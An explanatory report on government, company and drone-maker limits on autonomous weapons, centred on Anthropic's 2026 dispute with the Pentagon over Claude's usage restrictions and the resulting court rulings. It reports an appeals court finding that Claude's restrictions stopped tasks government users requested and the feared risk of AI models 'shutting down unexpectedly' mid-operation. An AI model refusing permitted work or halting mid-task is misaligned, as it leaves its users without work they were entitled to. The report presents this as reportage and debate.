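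Publicly available software falls short of a weapon that has passed realistic trials. Armies that have run such trials can keep their software secret, and export laws can punish a company that sells it without permission. For now, secrecy and these laws probably protect against large autonomous forces better than limits on flight time do.

That protection could disappear quickly, though, because a reliable targeting program needs to leak only once. Anyone who has it can copy it onto every drone they own, whereas a shipment of smuggled components supplies only a limited number of drones, and the buyer has to take the same risk again to get more. After such a leak, export controls could limit the size of an autonomous force only by limiting the supply of drones and components, which Russia has managed to obtain in very large quantities.

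## Limits set by governments and suppliers

Export controls restrict what foreigners can buy. A government can also limit what its own forces use, and a company can refuse to sell its products for certain purposes. These restrictions need no treaty, but whoever sets a limit can usually remove it just as easily.

### The American directive

The best-known national policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in 2012, following the work of the group that Scharre led, and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, each weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

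Senior Pentagon officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists several mostly defensive exceptions. For example, a supervised system that shoots down incoming weapons during a mass attack on a base is exempt. The exceptions mainly cover attacks on objects, so a drone built to find and kill people, like the one in *Slaughterbots*, would normally need approval.

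However, the directive does not prohibit such a drone. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 revision did not change either point.

*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that the department has never made clear what level of judgment is "appropriate", and that high-level officials can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". American officials have argued that no single level of supervision suits every weapon. That is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles has to react faster than a drone looking for trucks, but the lack of a fixed standard makes it hard for outsiders to show that the department has broken its own rule. Human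 Rights Watch (2023) adds that the United States would lose exclusive control over any autonomous weapons that left the country.

The directive does not bind the CIA or the police, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### Congress and a new command

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The military would also have to record how each system selected its targets and keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*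 (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority.

The bill would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that weapons work against opponents who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its bill would regulate autonomous attacks on people without banning them. Congress had not finished the bill by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for it to include robust safeguards.

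Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

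### Britain and France

Britain's defence ministry said in June 2022 that it opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". It also said that people could exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance, without watching it in real time. A drone that searched a defined area for a defined type of target might therefore be acceptable, although the British policy sounds stricter than the American directive because it rules out some weapons.

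France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. Because France defines full autonomy narrowly, the rejection has little practical effect. None of the three governments has ruled out developing weapons that select their own targets. The American policy is the most specific about which officials must approve them.

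### What AI companies forbid

Google once had the broadest public ban of the three leading American AI companies. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme that analysed drone video, it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. In its current principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. It still forbids users of its generative AI from using it to track people without their consent.

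OpenAI banned military uses of its models until January 2024, when it narrowed the rule to a ban on developing or using weapons. That December it announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril to improve defences against drones. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids customers to use its services to develop, buy or use weapons, or to build facial recognition databases without people's consent.

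Anthropic's public policy forbids weapons design and many kinds of surveillance, but its terms for military customers have been looser. By January 2026 those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

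All three companies have moved towards military work, and a government with its own contract may have permissions that ordinary customers lack. The public rules apply to small groups and lone attackers.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a wider deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

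Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon, Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given how serious a mistake could be. The Red Cross committee, by contrast, objects to machines making life-and-death decisions however well they work. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

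The Pentagon held that the law and its own commanders, not a supplier, should set the limits. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether a company could enforce limits on the Pentagon by contract than about what the Pentagon should do.

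Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

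The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments like the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The department made the designation formal on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

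OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns about both uses. But its published wording allowed all lawful purposes, and barred its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control. Directive 3000.09 does not generally require human control, so the clause added little to existing policy. OpenAI relied more on keeping its models in the cloud, under its own safeguards, which would keep them off the weapons themselves. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked.

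### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
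| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
| View of the motive | Unlawful retaliation for criticism | A dispute over an essential contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She found that the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could access Claude and disable it during a war. The company had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted even that argument, because it had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and was still discussing the use of a newer model.

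The government's best evidence of a "veto" was Michael's court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

The appeals court majority gave the Pentagon's judgment much more weight. It found that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Lin had discussed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. The majority also cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation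 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on those systems, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's ban at other agencies and Hegseth's wider boycott. Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are safe or lawful.

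On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

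### Drone makers

Drone makers can build limits into their products. For about a decade, DJI's software stopped its drones from taking off in or entering certain zones, such as those around airports, unless the company gave the pilot permission. In January 2025, DJI replaced these zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, and adopted the Federal Aviation Administration's maps.

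DJI argued that operators are responsible for their flights and that American rules did not require it to block anyone from flying. It also said that remote identification had made enforcement easier. DJI had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier. One practical argument for the change is that fire and police services sometimes had to wait for permission to fly in an emergency. But DJI announced it days after a small drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that the change could have an enormous effect on safety, especially among pilots who know little about airspace rules.

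Enforced zones mostly stop people who mean no harm, which still helps police at a stadium because they have fewer harmless drones to assess. A determined attacker could choose another drone, so losing the zones probably matters more for accidents than for mass killing.

DJI also suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, saying it did not want its drones used in combat. Both armies kept obtaining them through other sellers, since a manufacturer has little control over resale.

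### What supplier limits can do

A supplier can best enforce its limits when it runs the AI system on its own computers. It can then watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, which could hinder a small group that needed the system's help. It has less control when it gives the customer a copy. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude or enforce its two bans by technical means, so the bans depend on the Pentagon keeping its promise. Suppliers usually know least about how their systems are used in classified military work, where a mistake or an abuse could kill the most people.

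Suppliers cannot enforce even these limits on models that anyone can download. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted an early version for military purposes. A company cannot withdraw copies that people already have. Supplier limits also do not restrict states that can train their own models, and those states are among the most likely to build autonomous weapons in large numbers.

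The software that steers a small drone is very different from a large language model like Claude. Anthropic's ban on surveillance may therefore matter more for targeted killing than its ban on autonomous weapons. Language models can search and combine records about huge numbers of people, and targeting in Gaza already relied on software for similar work. A government denied one company's model could switch to another's, though switching would take time and the replacement might be worse.

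### Who should draw the line

Hegseth's main objection was that voters choose the commander-in-chief but not "tech executives". The appeals court majority likewise held that balancing the risks of military AI was a job for the president and the defence secretary. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. If armies came to depend on one or two companies, those companies' private rules could affect a war without any public debate.

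In reply, Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". It said it based its limits on its knowledge of how its own models fail, much as a manufacturer might say what its product cannot safely do, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, which also weakens his claim about a veto, because a company that its customer can replace has little power to stop an operation. For the same reason, one company's refusal achieves little by itself.

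The democratic objection is more persuasive against a supplier that secretly interferes with a weapon than against one that openly declines a contract. It applies to legislators as well as presidents. Directive 3000.09 and Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause are both executive decisions, and until Congress passes more specific rules, the department can largely interpret for itself what counts as lawful use of an autonomous weapon. Company limits can restrain a government in the meantime, but Google's reversal shows that managers can abandon them without a vote.
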